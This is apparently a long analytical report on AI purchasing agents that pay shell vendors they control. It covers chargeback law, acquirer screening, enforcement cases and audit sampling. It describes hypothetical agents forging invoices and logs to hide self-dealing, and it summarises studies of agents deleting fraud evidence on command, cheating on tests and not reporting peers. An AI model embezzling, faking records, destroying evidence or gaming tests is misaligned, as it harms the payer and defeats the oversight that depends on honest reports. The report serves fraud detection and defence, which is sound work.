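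Detecting the scheme sooner reduces the vendor's withdrawals more than a larger reserve does. Doubling the reserve in the last row of the table from 25% to 50% would reduce withdrawals over 14 months by about $725, while detecting the scheme one month earlier with the same reserve would reduce them by about $970. Detecting it after one month with no reserve would leave the vendor with $873 instead of more than $12,000.

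The vendor's processor sets the reserve, but the payer can choose how often somebody checks its agents' purchases. A reserve by itself returns nothing to the payer. If nobody disputes the charges, the processor releases the money to the vendor.

### When an agent's own charge counts as unauthorised

To get its money back through the card system, the payer needs grounds for a dispute. The most obvious claim, that nobody authorised the charge, is also the most likely to fail.

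Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by a US law firm, considers the position between a customer and its bank largely settled. Someone who hands payment credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, unless they had told the bank that they had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. The details depend on the kind of payment:

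- **Consumer debit payments.** The law presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended.
- **Consumer credit cards.** A charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions.
- **Wires and commercial payment orders.** If the bank follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

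Self-dealing gives the payer an argument that an ordinary bad purchase doesn't. Apparent authority normally protects a seller who reasonably believed the buyer had permission, but a shell vendor that the agent controls could not have reasonably believed this, because it was part of the scheme. The argument seems strong, but the payer would first have to prove who controls the vendor, and an issuer deciding a $499 dispute is unlikely to investigate that.

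If an outsider manipulates an agent into making a payment, the payment probably still counts as authorized, because the agent used credentials that the payer gave it. A payer who wants to withdraw that authorization should notify the issuer as well as switch off the agent, because charges made after the notice are much easier to contest.

Non-delivery is usually the better ground for disputing a charge. US law lets consumers dispute a credit card purchase that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. A company's rights depend more on its card agreement and the network's rules, but card sellers such as Mercury keep ordinary dispute rights for agent cards. If Harbor Cloud Tools charged $499 for backup software that doesn't exist, the payer has a good case.

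The company still has to win the dispute. The issuer will ask the vendor for proof, and the vendor can send an invoice, a licence key and perhaps the agent's message confirming that the backups ran, so the company needs evidence from someone other than the vendor or the agent. If the vendor delivered something, as in a pass-through scheme or the file-conversion example, the company can't claim non-delivery. That claim would also fail against Northline Supply, the real wholesaler that adds 15%, because every item arrived at the price the company's own agent accepted.

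In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Bank rules largely ignore this distinction, but it has more force against the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin sees this as the unsettled part of the law, where courts would look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Visa requires firms that let users place orders through AI agents to register, enforce limits that match the user's instructions and keep transaction records. Those records could be the payer's best evidence, though following Visa's rules doesn't protect a firm from its customers' claims.

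Opinions are still forming about who should pay for losses caused by AI agents. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Regulators are looking at whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

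### How long the payer has

Dispute deadlines affect how much a payer can recover more than payout delays do. The deadline is 60 days under US consumer rules and 110 days for cards that Stripe issues. Card networks allow up to 120 days, according to *Credit Card Processing*, a guide by the consultancy Merchant Cost Consulting. *Rolling Reserves*, a help page from the processor Paynt, says reserves typically last 90 to 180 days to match the chargeback period.

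If somebody notices the agent diverting $1,000 a month after one month, the payer can dispute all of it under the 110-day limit. If somebody notices after 14 months, the payer can dispute only the last 110 days' charges, which come to about $3,700, or roughly a quarter of the total. The payer cannot recover the other $10,300 through a chargeback, even with complete proof. Early detection therefore stops further charges and keeps the earlier ones within the deadline.

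A payer that finds an old scheme can still ask Stripe to reverse the payments to cardholders, which its policy allows but does not require. After 14 months of regular payouts, though, the vendor's Stripe account would have little left.

### Who pays when the vendor has emptied its account

If the payer wins a dispute after the vendor has withdrawn the money, the processor takes the disputed amount from the vendor's balance and any reserve. If that isn't enough, it can debit the bank account linked to the merchant account. Stripe (2026) reserves this right in its service terms, and Square's *Payment Disputes Process* describes the same step. The debit recovers nothing if the vendor has emptied that account too, as a careful thief would.

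The processor then bears the loss, or its acquirer does if the processor can't pay. In the 14-month example with a 25% reserve, a payer that won all its disputes would recover about $3,700. The processor would hold about $820 of the vendor's money and have to find the remaining $2,900 or so elsewhere. With no reserve, it would hold less than $100.

So a payer with a valid and timely dispute should get its money back even if the vendor has spent it, which weakens the third premise for card payments. How fast the money leaves mostly determines whether the vendor or its processor bears the loss. The payer's recovery depends on noticing in time and having proof. A payer that pays an endpoint from a wallet has no such protection.

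If a retailer's agent charges the company card at the retailer's own online shop, a chargeback gains the retailer nothing, because the refund would come from its own money. It would probably also have to pay a dispute fee.

For charges outside the dispute window, the payer has to pursue a person or a company. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that an agent can't be held legally responsible under existing US law. The possible defendants are whoever opened the vendor's account, whoever directed the agent and perhaps the agent's supplier. A plea agreement can require full repayment, as the Virginia secretary's does, but the payer will recover only what the person can pay.

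## Transaction laundering and how acquirers look for false merchants

Acquirers and payment facilitators have their own reasons to look for false merchants, because a processor has to cover the chargebacks when a merchant empties its account and disappears. They developed their methods mainly to catch merchants that cheat the public or the banks. A shell vendor that an agent uses to pay itself cheats only the payer, and it can pass many checks that would expose an ordinary fraudster.

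### What counts as transaction laundering

Transaction laundering means processing payments for an undisclosed business through another merchant's account. For example, a florist might let an unlicensed online pharmacy run its sales through the florist's account. The pharmacy's customers then see the florist's name on their card statements, and the acquirer has never vetted the pharmacy. *Visa Integrity Risk Program*, a help page from the payment processor Nuvei, lists transaction laundering among the frequent violations of Mastercard's rules. People often confuse it with three other practices.

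| Practice | Is there a real sale? | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction laundering | Usually | Which business made the sale |
| Charging a card one holds, with no sale | No | That anything was sold |
| False category code | Yes | The kind of business |
| Money laundering in general | Not necessarily | Where the money came from |

The agent behind Harbor Cloud Tools, the invented shell vendor, charges the payer's card through an account it controls. There is no sale, so there is no hidden seller. The Virginia secretary did the same at Square, under a series of false names. If the agent instead ran the charges through an account that a real shop had opened, that would also be transaction laundering.

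Money laundering is much broader than transaction laundering, since it covers any attempt to disguise the proceeds of crime. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, notes that banks and regulators have historically seen cards as a lower money-laundering risk than other financial products. When a dishonest spender charges a card, the charge is the theft, and laundering starts only if they later hide where the money came from.

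Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires acquirers to review merchants periodically for transaction laundering. The separate Valid Transactions Rule covers charges with no genuine sale behind them, and an issuer that learns of a violation must tell Mastercard immediately. Acquirers must also give each merchant the category code that best describes its business.

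US telemarketing law calls transaction laundering by an older name, credit card laundering. Under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a merchant may not put a telemarketing charge into the card system if the sale wasn't between that merchant and the cardholder, unless the card system allows it. The rule also forbids anyone to give a seller substantial help while knowing about the laundering or deliberately avoiding finding out, which lets the government pursue payment processors. The rule would not cover an agent paying Harbor Cloud Tools over the web, because there is no telemarketing, but fraud law would. Prosecutors in the Colorado shell company case brought wire fraud charges.

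### How acquirers search

Acquirers start looking for false merchants before the first sale, through identity checks at account opening and a wider review called underwriting. Mastercard requires the acquirer or facilitator to confirm that the applicant runs a genuine business and that its name doesn't belong to another company. It also lists records the acquirer may hold, including photographs of the premises, a stock check and invoices from the merchant's suppliers. A vendor with nothing to sell would struggle to produce these, but Mastercard doesn't require them from every applicant.

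Acquirers must also look up each applicant in MATCH, Mastercard's list of merchants that other acquirers have dropped for reasons such as fraud or excessive chargebacks. Each failure to do so can cost up to $5,000. Visa's *Payment Facilitator and Marketplace Risk Guide* covers a similar Visa service. These lists are good at stopping known offenders from moving to a new processor, but they don't identify first-time offenders.

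Reviewers check whether a merchant's website matches its stated business, and look for signs that nobody is running the site, such as customer service that never answers. Since July 2026, acquirers have had to scan a new merchant's website and check for transaction laundering before the merchant can take its first payment, according to *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*, a commentary by the consultancy Cartis Payments. A reviewer can also make a test purchase to see whether the goods exist and whose merchant account takes the money.

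Once sales start, the acquirer compares them with what the merchant said it would do. Mastercard requires acquirers to compare the number and value of each day's sales with an average over at least 90 days. For a new merchant, the acquirer uses the turnover in the merchant's business plan or compares it with other merchants in the same category. If the owner, country or type of business changes, the acquirer must repeat the original screening.

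Acquirers can also look for links between accounts. Two accounts that share an owner, a payout bank account or a device probably belong to the same people, whatever names they use. Mastercard applies the same idea to buyers by requiring acquirers to watch for an unusual number of online card payments from one device, email address or delivery address. Checking for a shared owner or bank account would have given the best chance of connecting the Language Institute supervisor's ten Square accounts.

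Many acquirers buy this work from specialist monitoring firms. If Mastercard finds a violation first and the acquirer stops it within two business days, Mastercard can reduce the fine by 75% if the acquirer uses an approved firm and follows the programme's rules, or by 25% if it doesn't. An acquirer that finds and stops the problem before Mastercard finds it can avoid the whole fine, whether or not it meets those conditions.

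Mastercard's conditions for its monitoring programme set no minimum rate at which firms must detect false merchants. They do set deadlines, such as five business days to report a suspected violation, and require an explanation of any miss. Mastercard does set an accuracy limit for tools that verify cardholders online, which may wrongly accept no more than 0.01% of impostors.

### Chargeback thresholds and penalties

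The card networks measure merchants mostly by complaints. Visa (2025) uses a single ratio, based on the number of online and other remote payments, not their value. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the processor Checkout.com, gives the 2026 formula:

ratio = (payments reported as fraud + fraud disputes + other disputes) ÷ settled payments

A fraudulent charge that the issuer reports and the cardholder also disputes therefore counts twice. Mastercard divides a month's chargebacks by the previous month's sales. Chase's *Mastercard Excessive Chargeback Merchant (ECM) Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) gives the ECM programme's two levels. They still apply, but Mastercard will add stricter categories in April 2027, according to *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program Explained* by ChargebackHelp, which sells chargeback services.

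| Programme | Threshold | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, merchant | 1.5% or more, with over 1,500 reports and disputes a month | $8 per report or dispute |
| Visa, acquirer | 0.5% across all its merchants; higher level at 0.7% | $4 per report or dispute; $8 at the higher level |
| Mastercard, excessive chargebacks | 100 chargebacks a month and 1.5%; higher level at 300 and 3% | Fees that depend on the number of months |
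| Mastercard from April 2027, high disputes | At least 5 sales, $5,000 in fraud and disputes, and 5% | None for six months, then $5,000 to $25,000 a month |
| Mastercard from April 2027, excessive disputes | At least 5 sales, $10,000 in fraud and disputes, and 50% | $5,000 in the first month, up to $300,000 a month |

The Visa merchant figures apply outside the Middle East and North Africa. Because of the minimum of 1,500, a merchant whose ratio is exactly 1.5% needs about 100,000 sales a month to enter the programme, which is aimed at merchants that cause trouble on a large scale.

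Mastercard has a separate penalty for transaction laundering. For each merchant involved, it can charge the acquirer $200,000, or $2,500 a day if the acquirer can prove that the practice began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. *BRAM and VIRP Basics Info Sheet* (2023), from the monitoring firm LegitScript, confirms that Visa also fines acquirers for transaction laundering.

Mastercard added a faster test on 24 July 2026. Mastercard says acquirers and facilitators now have 72 hours to begin investigating a merchant that shows certain signs of a scam, and must cut it off if they confirm one. *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?*, also from Checkout.com, gives the triggers for merchants with less than six months of history and more than 500 payments a month. These include refunds and chargebacks that together exceed 5% of purchases over 30 days, and reports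 from two separate issuers that the merchant tricked a cardholder into paying.

### Processors that ignored the signs

In May 2026 a federal judge in Nevada held the payment processor Cliq, formerly CardFlex, in contempt of a 2015 court order. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had obtained the order, which required the company to screen and monitor risky merchants. The ruling, *Federal Trade Commission v. Cardflex, Inc* (2026), describes most of the detection methods above and how Cliq failed to use them.

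One Cliq client, Target Fulfillment, sold dietary supplements deceptively through accounts in the names of shell companies. Some of those companies were only weeks old, their supposed owners had no part in the business, and the websites they submitted were obviously false. Cliq processed about $53 million for the client in two years, net of refunds and chargebacks. The chargeback rate was above 1% in every month from February 2021 to December 2022, even though the client ran charges on prepaid cards through its own accounts to make the rate look lower. A Cliq executive confronted the client about those charges in March 2021, but Cliq went on to process another $36 million for it.

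Cliq's own monitoring identified 168 merchants that had crossed the order's thresholds. It didn't investigate 77 of them and kept processing payments for 25 of those. The FTC (2026) also says that Cliq handled hundreds of millions of dollars for merchants on the MATCH list. When Cliq's bank told it to drop one large client, Cliq objected that this client and another made up 20% of its business.

The FTC asked for $52.9 million, roughly what Target Fulfillment's customers had lost. The judge set the sanction at $6.5 million, because a processor keeps only a small fee on each sale. Cliq said it had received $1.58 million in revenue from this client.

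In September the processor Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million to settle a similar complaint. The FTC alleges that Nuvei processed more than $30 million between 2017 and 2023 for Reimage, a tech support scam, and accepted merchants that other processors had dropped for fraud or excessive chargebacks. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with UK-Based Payment Processor Over Alleged Tech Support Scams* (2025) describes an earlier settlement that also concerned tech support scams.

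In Cliq's case the detection methods worked well enough, but the company had financial reasons to disregard the results. A processor has no such reason to protect a vendor as small as Harbor Cloud Tools, but it also has little reason to investigate. No customer is complaining, and a few hours of an analyst's time could use up most of what the processor earns from the account in a year.

### A merchant with one customer

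Suppose Harbor Cloud Tools charges the payer's card $499 four times a month. A real person is named on the account, and the vendor has never appeared on MATCH. Its website describes backup software, which fits its category code, and its sales are small and steady. A test purchase might expose it if no software arrived, but acquirers are unlikely to test a merchant this small.

The chargeback programmes won't detect it either. The only customer is the agent's employer, which doesn't know about the fraud, so the chargeback rate is zero. If the employer discovered the scheme and disputed three months of charges at once, the 12 disputes would still be far below the minimums that Visa and Mastercard apply to merchants today. The April 2027 rules would come much closer to flagging the merchant, because the disputes would total about $6,000, above the $5,000 minimum, but four sales a month is one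 short of the required five. Under either set of rules, a programme could flag the merchant only after the employer had found the fraud itself.

Mastercard has a test for merchants that collude with cardholders. The merchant must have taken at least $50,000 in 120 days, and either half of that must have come from cards whose holders ran up debts and abandoned them, or the merchant must show several warning signs, such as a high share of reported fraud, many declined charges and a short history. ChargebackHelp reports that in April 2027 the minimum will fall to $10,000 in 30 days, but Harbor Cloud Tools takes only about $2,000 in that time. The bigger obstacle is that the test is meant to protect issuers from cardholders who never pay. An employer whose agent buys from Harbor Cloud Tools pays its card bill every month, so the issuer has no loss to report.

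The acquirer can still see that the account is new and that all its money comes from one payer. Mastercard requires acquirers to monitor repeated charges to the same card, so they should already have this information. But a wholesaler with one customer or a freelance bookkeeper with one client could produce the same pattern.

Shared technical traces are probably stronger evidence. A facilitator can often see which device or network the buyer used at checkout, and which one the merchant uses to manage its account. If they match, the buyer may well be the seller. Shop owners do test their own checkouts, but they seldom make four $499 payments a month to do so. A match is still not proof, because a freelancer who works in a client's office might share the client's network. It is also weaker evidence for AI agents, because many run at the same few cloud providers, so unrelated buyers and sellers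 could appear to come from the same place.

### Why most flagged merchants are honest

Because false merchants are rare, even an accurate test mostly flags honest ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 new merchants is false, and a test catches 90% of the false ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest ones. These are illustrative numbers, and the test is better than many in practice might be. Among 100,000 new merchants:

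| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False merchants | 100 | 90 |
| Honest merchants | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,088 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged merchants, about 4%, are false. If an analyst spends half an hour on each flagged merchant, the acquirer pays for 1,044 hours of work, or nearly 12 hours for every false merchant found. About 2,000 honest businesses also have to answer questions.

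Catching more of the false merchants barely changes the share of flagged merchants that are false. A test that caught all 100 would raise that share to 4.8%, while cutting the proportion of honest merchants wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 31%. An acquirer therefore gains much more from a test that flags fewer honest merchants.

One way for acquirers to cope is to run a second test on only the flagged merchants. If it is as accurate as the first and independent of it, 81 false merchants and 40 honest ones remain flagged, so two-thirds of those flagged are false. But the two tests together miss 19 of the original 100 false merchants. Real tests are rarely independent, because a new business with a thin website looks suspicious on all of them.

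Acquirers can also search where false merchants are more common. If 1 in 50 merchants in some risky trade were false, 48% of those flagged by the original test would be false. Mastercard requires acquirers to register merchants in trades such as online gambling and tobacco, and recommends screening them again every year. This helps the public but does little for a payer whose agent buys from a supposed software company.

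Acquirers can also respond to a weak signal with a small step, such as asking for a document, delaying a payout or adding a reserve, and close the account only if the merchant's answers are unsatisfactory. For merchants in most of Europe, Mastercard advises acquirers to pause payment when monitoring finds signs of transaction laundering. This delays an honest merchant by a few days, but it may force a false merchant to account for a business that doesn't exist.

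By the same arithmetic, having only one payer is weak evidence that a merchant is false. If all false merchants and one in ten honest new merchants have only one payer, about 1% of single-payer merchants are false. The share that are shell vendors set up by employees or agents could be much lower, since most false merchants presumably aim to take money from the public.

### Joining the two sides of a charge

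A natural reply is that issuers and acquirers could find a vendor that belongs to the spender if they compared their records.

The networks already connect issuers and acquirers for some purposes. Issuers report fraud to Mastercard's Fraud and Loss Database, and Mastercard uses those reports to warn the acquirer of a suspicious merchant. The rule about two issuers reporting a scam works similarly, since one issuer alone might not see a pattern. In May 2026 Mastercard described Merchant Trust Services, a product that combines scattered signals into an assessment of each merchant for acquirers and issuers.

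These methods all pool information about whether a merchant is bad in general, but self-dealing involves one merchant and one payer. Harbor Cloud Tools has no other victims, so its merchant-level score would probably look fine. To catch it, somebody would have to compare the merchant's owner with the people who control that payer's cards.

Mastercard advises digital wallets and cryptocurrency sellers to block a purchase when the cardholder's family name differs from the account holder's, because a mismatch suggests the card is stolen. For a vendor paid from a company card, the warning sign would instead be a match between the cardholder's name and the name on the vendor's account. This check might have caught the Virginia secretary if her Square account and her company cards both carried her name.

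It would work less well when the names differ. The Colorado vice president did business under his stepdaughter's identity, and an AI agent's card may carry only the company's name. The payer could give its issuer a list of the people who build, direct and maintain its agents. The issuer would then need to check that list against merchants' owners without revealing either side's personal data to the other, a privacy problem that can probably be solved.

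Some matches would be innocent, as when a director owns one of the suppliers and has told the board. But these false alarms would be far easier to resolve than an acquirer's, because the payer can usually ask the director or check a register of interests.

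## Who would notice: independent receipt, audits and tips

The argument's fourth premise is that nobody else reliably checks that a purchase was real. Acquirers rarely look at a vendor as small as Harbor Cloud Tools, and a payer can't dispute a charge it hasn't noticed, so someone on the payer's side has to check.

Companies usually rely on two controls against this kind of fraud. Separation of duties means giving the request, approval, payment and record of delivery to different people, so a thief needs an accomplice. Independent receipt means that someone other than the spender confirms that the purchase arrived, so the vendor has to supply something.

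Both controls often fail. Accomplices are common. In ACFE's 2026 survey, 49% of cases involved two or more people, and the median loss in those cases was $224,000, compared with $55,000 when one person acted alone. Proof of receipt is also often missing, as it was in the 2008 federal audit.

### Why digital services are hard to check

A warehouse clerk can open a box and count the laptops. With backup software, often only the buyer knows whether it works.

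An AI agent makes fraud harder to notice because it can write every record of the purchase. For example, it could request a backup service, file the invoice and log that last night's backup ran. An auditor who compares these records will find that they agree, because the agent wrote them all. Human fraudsters already falsify records. They created false paper documents in 39% of ACFE's cases and false electronic ones in 28%, and they did nothing to hide the fraud in only 11%. An agent could work much faster, writing an invoice, a delivery note and a month of matching log entries in minutes.

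An agent can also do the work that it pays a fictitious vendor for. Suppose it pays Harbor Cloud Tools $499 to tidy a customer database, then tidies the database with its ordinary tools. The result is good, so a manager who inspects it will approve the charge. Network records might show that no data went to the vendor, but a careful agent could send the file to a server it controls and back.

For most purchases, though, somebody with no stake can find better evidence than the agent's own account.

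| Purchase | What the agent can supply | What someone with no stake can check |
|---|---|---|
| Backup service | A log entry for each backup | Whether a colleague can get an old file back |
| Software licence | A licence key | Whether the staff who need the software can sign in |
| Market data | A saved copy | A gateway's copy of what the seller sent, compared with another source |
| Computing time | A summary of the hours used | The provider's own usage record, and an estimate of how long the job should take |

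### How human frauds come to light

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey. Internal audit found 15% and management review 13%. Automated transaction monitoring found about 3%, slightly fewer than people found by accident, but the frauds it found had run for a median of 7 months, compared with 12 months for those that tips exposed.

Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Tips from employees exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds. A shell vendor has no other customers to complain about it, so tips from colleagues probably matter even more in self-dealing cases. A tip ended the Forest Service scheme.

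ACFE also compares organisations that had a given control with those that didn't. These are seven of its 18 controls.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
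| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% |
| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% |

ACFE calls management review, data monitoring and surprise audits the most effective controls, and they may well be, but the survey can't establish it. All 18 controls were associated with lower losses, even a code of conduct, which many of the perpetrators had presumably signed. Organisations with employee support programmes lost 36% less but detected fraud no faster. Most likely, well-run organisations tend to have many of these controls at once and lose less for several reasons.

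The choice of cases causes a further problem. Each examiner described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and only if they were reasonably sure who did it. A control that prevents a fraud leaves no case to report. A control that uncovers small frauds can also look as if it reduces losses when it doesn't. Suppose 100 companies with data monitoring and 100 without it each suffer one fraud, and in both groups 60 frauds cost $50,000 and 40 cost $200,000. The monitored companies find all of theirs, while the others find only the large ones. The median reported loss is then 75% lower with monitoring ($50,000 instead of $200,000), although both groups lost $11 million.

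ACFE's claim that trained employees were more than twice as likely to give a useful tip has a similar weakness. It compares the 71% of employee whistleblowers who had received fraud training with the 29% who hadn't. But 67% of the organisations trained their employees, so trained people would have given about two-thirds of the tips even if training made no difference. Allowing for that brings the ratio down to about 1.2.

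### A randomised test on Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured the effect of audits by randomly varying the chance of an audit across 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a road with public money. The average project cost about $8,900. After the budgets were final but before building began, 283 villages learned that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. The other 325 kept the usual chance of about 4%.

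Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. After construction, his engineers dug ten sample holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost without theft. The missing money is the gap between the cost estimated from these data and the cost in the village's accounts.

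In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. If audits did nothing, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Including culverts and other side works, the reduction was 9.1 percentage points, which would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A stricter comparison cut the estimate for the road alone to 4.8 points, which could easily be chance, but left the wider estimate at 9 points. Audits probably reduced theft, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that the savings were more than enough to make the audits cost-effective. This is encouraging because, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, the audit agency was itself often considered corrupt.

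Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, so the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Olken found the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. An AI agent doesn't stand for election, so the threat of an audit may not influence it in the same way.

The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork. In 28% of villages, for example, they found too little documentation that materials had arrived. Missing documentation is rarely enough to prove theft, which may be why about a fifth of the money was still missing even when an audit was certain. The holes the engineers dug were a much better check because nobody in the village could write the results.

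Almost all the missing money came from inflated quantities. Anyone can look up the price of gravel, so village officials billed for more gravel than they used. An agent buying a standard service such as computing time would have the same reason to inflate the hours rather than the price. The officials also gave more project jobs to relatives when they expected an audit, presumably because the auditors didn't check who was hired.

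Olken also tried something closer to tips. In some villages, hundreds of invitations raised attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for the money by about 40%, but the average effect on missing money was small. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, bypassing the village government. A reanalysis of the data by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), also called *Monitoring Corruption*, found that this participation reduced missing spending in villages without a promised audit, but not in villages with one. People may stop watching once they think an auditor will. A company that installs an automatic checker should therefore expect fewer tips from its staff.

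### When the colleagues are AI agents

A company that replaces its purchasing clerk and bookkeeper with AI agents loses two people who might have reported fraud. Whether agents would report it is a fairly new question, and experiments in 2026 had mixed results.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, April 2026) reports a test of 16 AI models, each acting as a surveillance agent at an invented cryptocurrency firm with the power to send and delete staff messages. Each model read that an employee had found evidence of fraud by the chief executive and planned to tell federal investigators. The chief executive then invited the employee to the basement. The employee, stuck and bleeding, wrote to a colleague for help, and the chief executive told the agent to delete everything the employee had sent that day.

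Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times per model. The agents deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they first reasoned openly about the fraud or violence. Twelve models complied at least half the time, and seven complied every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied. Refusing does not alert anyone, however, and agents tried to warn someone or get help in only 16 runs, ten of them with GPT-5.2.

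These numbers mostly measure obedience to a dishonest boss, because the instructions told the agent to obey the chief executive, protect profits and delete suspicious messages to shield the firm from liability. They don't show how often agents would hide a billing scheme. In a billing scheme the company is the victim, so an agent told to protect profits would have a reason to report the thief. The closest match to the test is the Colorado case, where the chief executive was stealing from his own company.

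Small changes in wording also changed the results. In earlier trials, GPT-4.1 refused when the chief executive admitted to murder, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes complied when the word "bleeding" was missing. Some models may have behaved well because they recognised a test, or badly because they treated the scenario as fiction. All 16 models are now about a year old or older. The experiment still shows that an agent can knowingly destroy evidence of a fraud because the person giving it orders asked it to. An agent that reports only to the person who directs the spending is therefore a poor source of tips.

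*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) is a more careful test that put agents in a position closer to that of a colleague. It used 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model and one scripted teammate. Every agent had a coding task it couldn't pass honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. In a third of the teams, the scripted teammate said in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did.

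About 30% of the 420 agents in those teams mentioned the cheating in their final report to the user. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 87% to 97% of the time, while the other five models did so 0% to 20% of the time. Telling agents that a human auditor read the chat made almost no difference (31% against 29%). GPT-5.6 Sol agents never read the message, because they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed.

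Nobody had asked these agents to report on each other, so an explicit duty to do so might raise reporting rates a lot. The stakes were also low, since cheating on a faulty test is less serious than stealing. But the two Claude models that usually reported the cheating were also the only ones that never cheated. If a company uses one model for every job, the agents working alongside the one most likely to divert money may be the least likely to report it. Using models from different developers for buying and bookkeeping would reduce that risk.

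Warnings help when they come early and in the right place. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes networks of agents in which cheating was at 12% after three rounds when honest members warned the others, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Once a team had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. A note that an honest agent left in the record above its code had no clear effect. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without it.

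*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes building whistleblowers into multi-agent systems. One version pays agents a bounty for reporting the agents they work with. Another uses a "shadow" agent that monitors messages and prices, takes no part in the work and is rewarded only for detection. The shadow agent looks better suited to purchasing, because an agent that shares the work may have a reason to protect the team. Either kind could raise false alarms to earn its reward, so someone would have to check the reports.

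### A check a payer could run

Without waiting for a tip, a payer can have a separate verifier do the checking, have people review a random sample of purchases, and accept proof of delivery only from someone with no stake in the sale.

The verifier can be another AI model if it has its own login and collects its own evidence. It should get the charge from the card issuer and the usage record from the provider. It should also keep no long-term memory of working with the buyer.

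AI models can review text cheaply. Ozer and colleagues paid $26.23 to have two models judge 1,452 texts, or about 1.8 cents per text for both. A human who hadn't seen the models' verdicts agreed with the final verdict on 94% of the sampled reports about teammates. Checking a purchase takes more reading and a few lookups, so 10 cents per purchase is a more cautious guess.

Human review costs far more. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and needs ten minutes to ask the person who wanted the purchase whether it arrived, each review costs $10. If 1,000 agents each make ten purchases a month, the AI verifier would check all 10,000. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of them, and people review those along with a random 5%.

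| Step | Purchases | Monthly cost | Cost per purchase, averaged over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI verifier | 10,000 | $1,000 | 10 cents |
| Random human reviews | 500 | $5,000 | 50 cents |
| Human reviews of false alarms | 200 | $2,000 | 20 cents |
| Total | | $8,000 | 80 cents |

The reviews take about 117 hours a month, less than the 167 hours it would take to spend one minute approving every purchase, and each ten-minute review leaves time to ask a colleague a question. A review cost of eighty cents is small for a $499 charge but is eighty times the price of a one-cent data request. For tiny payments, the payer should review each seller's monthly total instead.

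How large the random sample needs to be depends on how rare false charges are. If one charge in n is false, and a reviewer always recognises a false one, the chance that m random reviews include at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m

Solving for the number of reviews gives

m = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − 1/n)

For a 95% chance this is close to 3n.

| False charges | Reviews for a 50% chance | Reviews for a 90% chance | Reviews for a 95% chance |
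|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 230 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The sampling rate is m divided by the total number of purchases. If the payer makes 10,000 purchases a month and one in 100 is false, reviewing 3% of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false purchase. The formula assumes that purchases far outnumber reviews. If a batch contains only one false charge, the payer must review 95% of the batch, whatever its size, for a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling is good at finding repeated fraud but nearly useless against a single theft, for which the card's limit is better protection.

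Harbor Cloud Tools charges $499 four times a month. If the payer samples 5% of charges, it will first review one from this vendor after 20 charges on average, which is five months and about $10,000. At 20%, it will do so after five charges and about $2,500. The payer would have to review about 15% of charges to have a 90% chance of catching the vendor within Stripe's 110-day dispute period, while every charge is still recoverable. If reviewers recognise only half of the false charges they see, the sampling rate has to double.

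Reviewing the first charge from every new vendor takes less work than reviewing every purchase, because new vendors are far fewer. A proper check of that first charge could limit the company's loss from Harbor Cloud Tools to $499. Later charges still need random reviews, because a vendor could deliver real software once and then stop.

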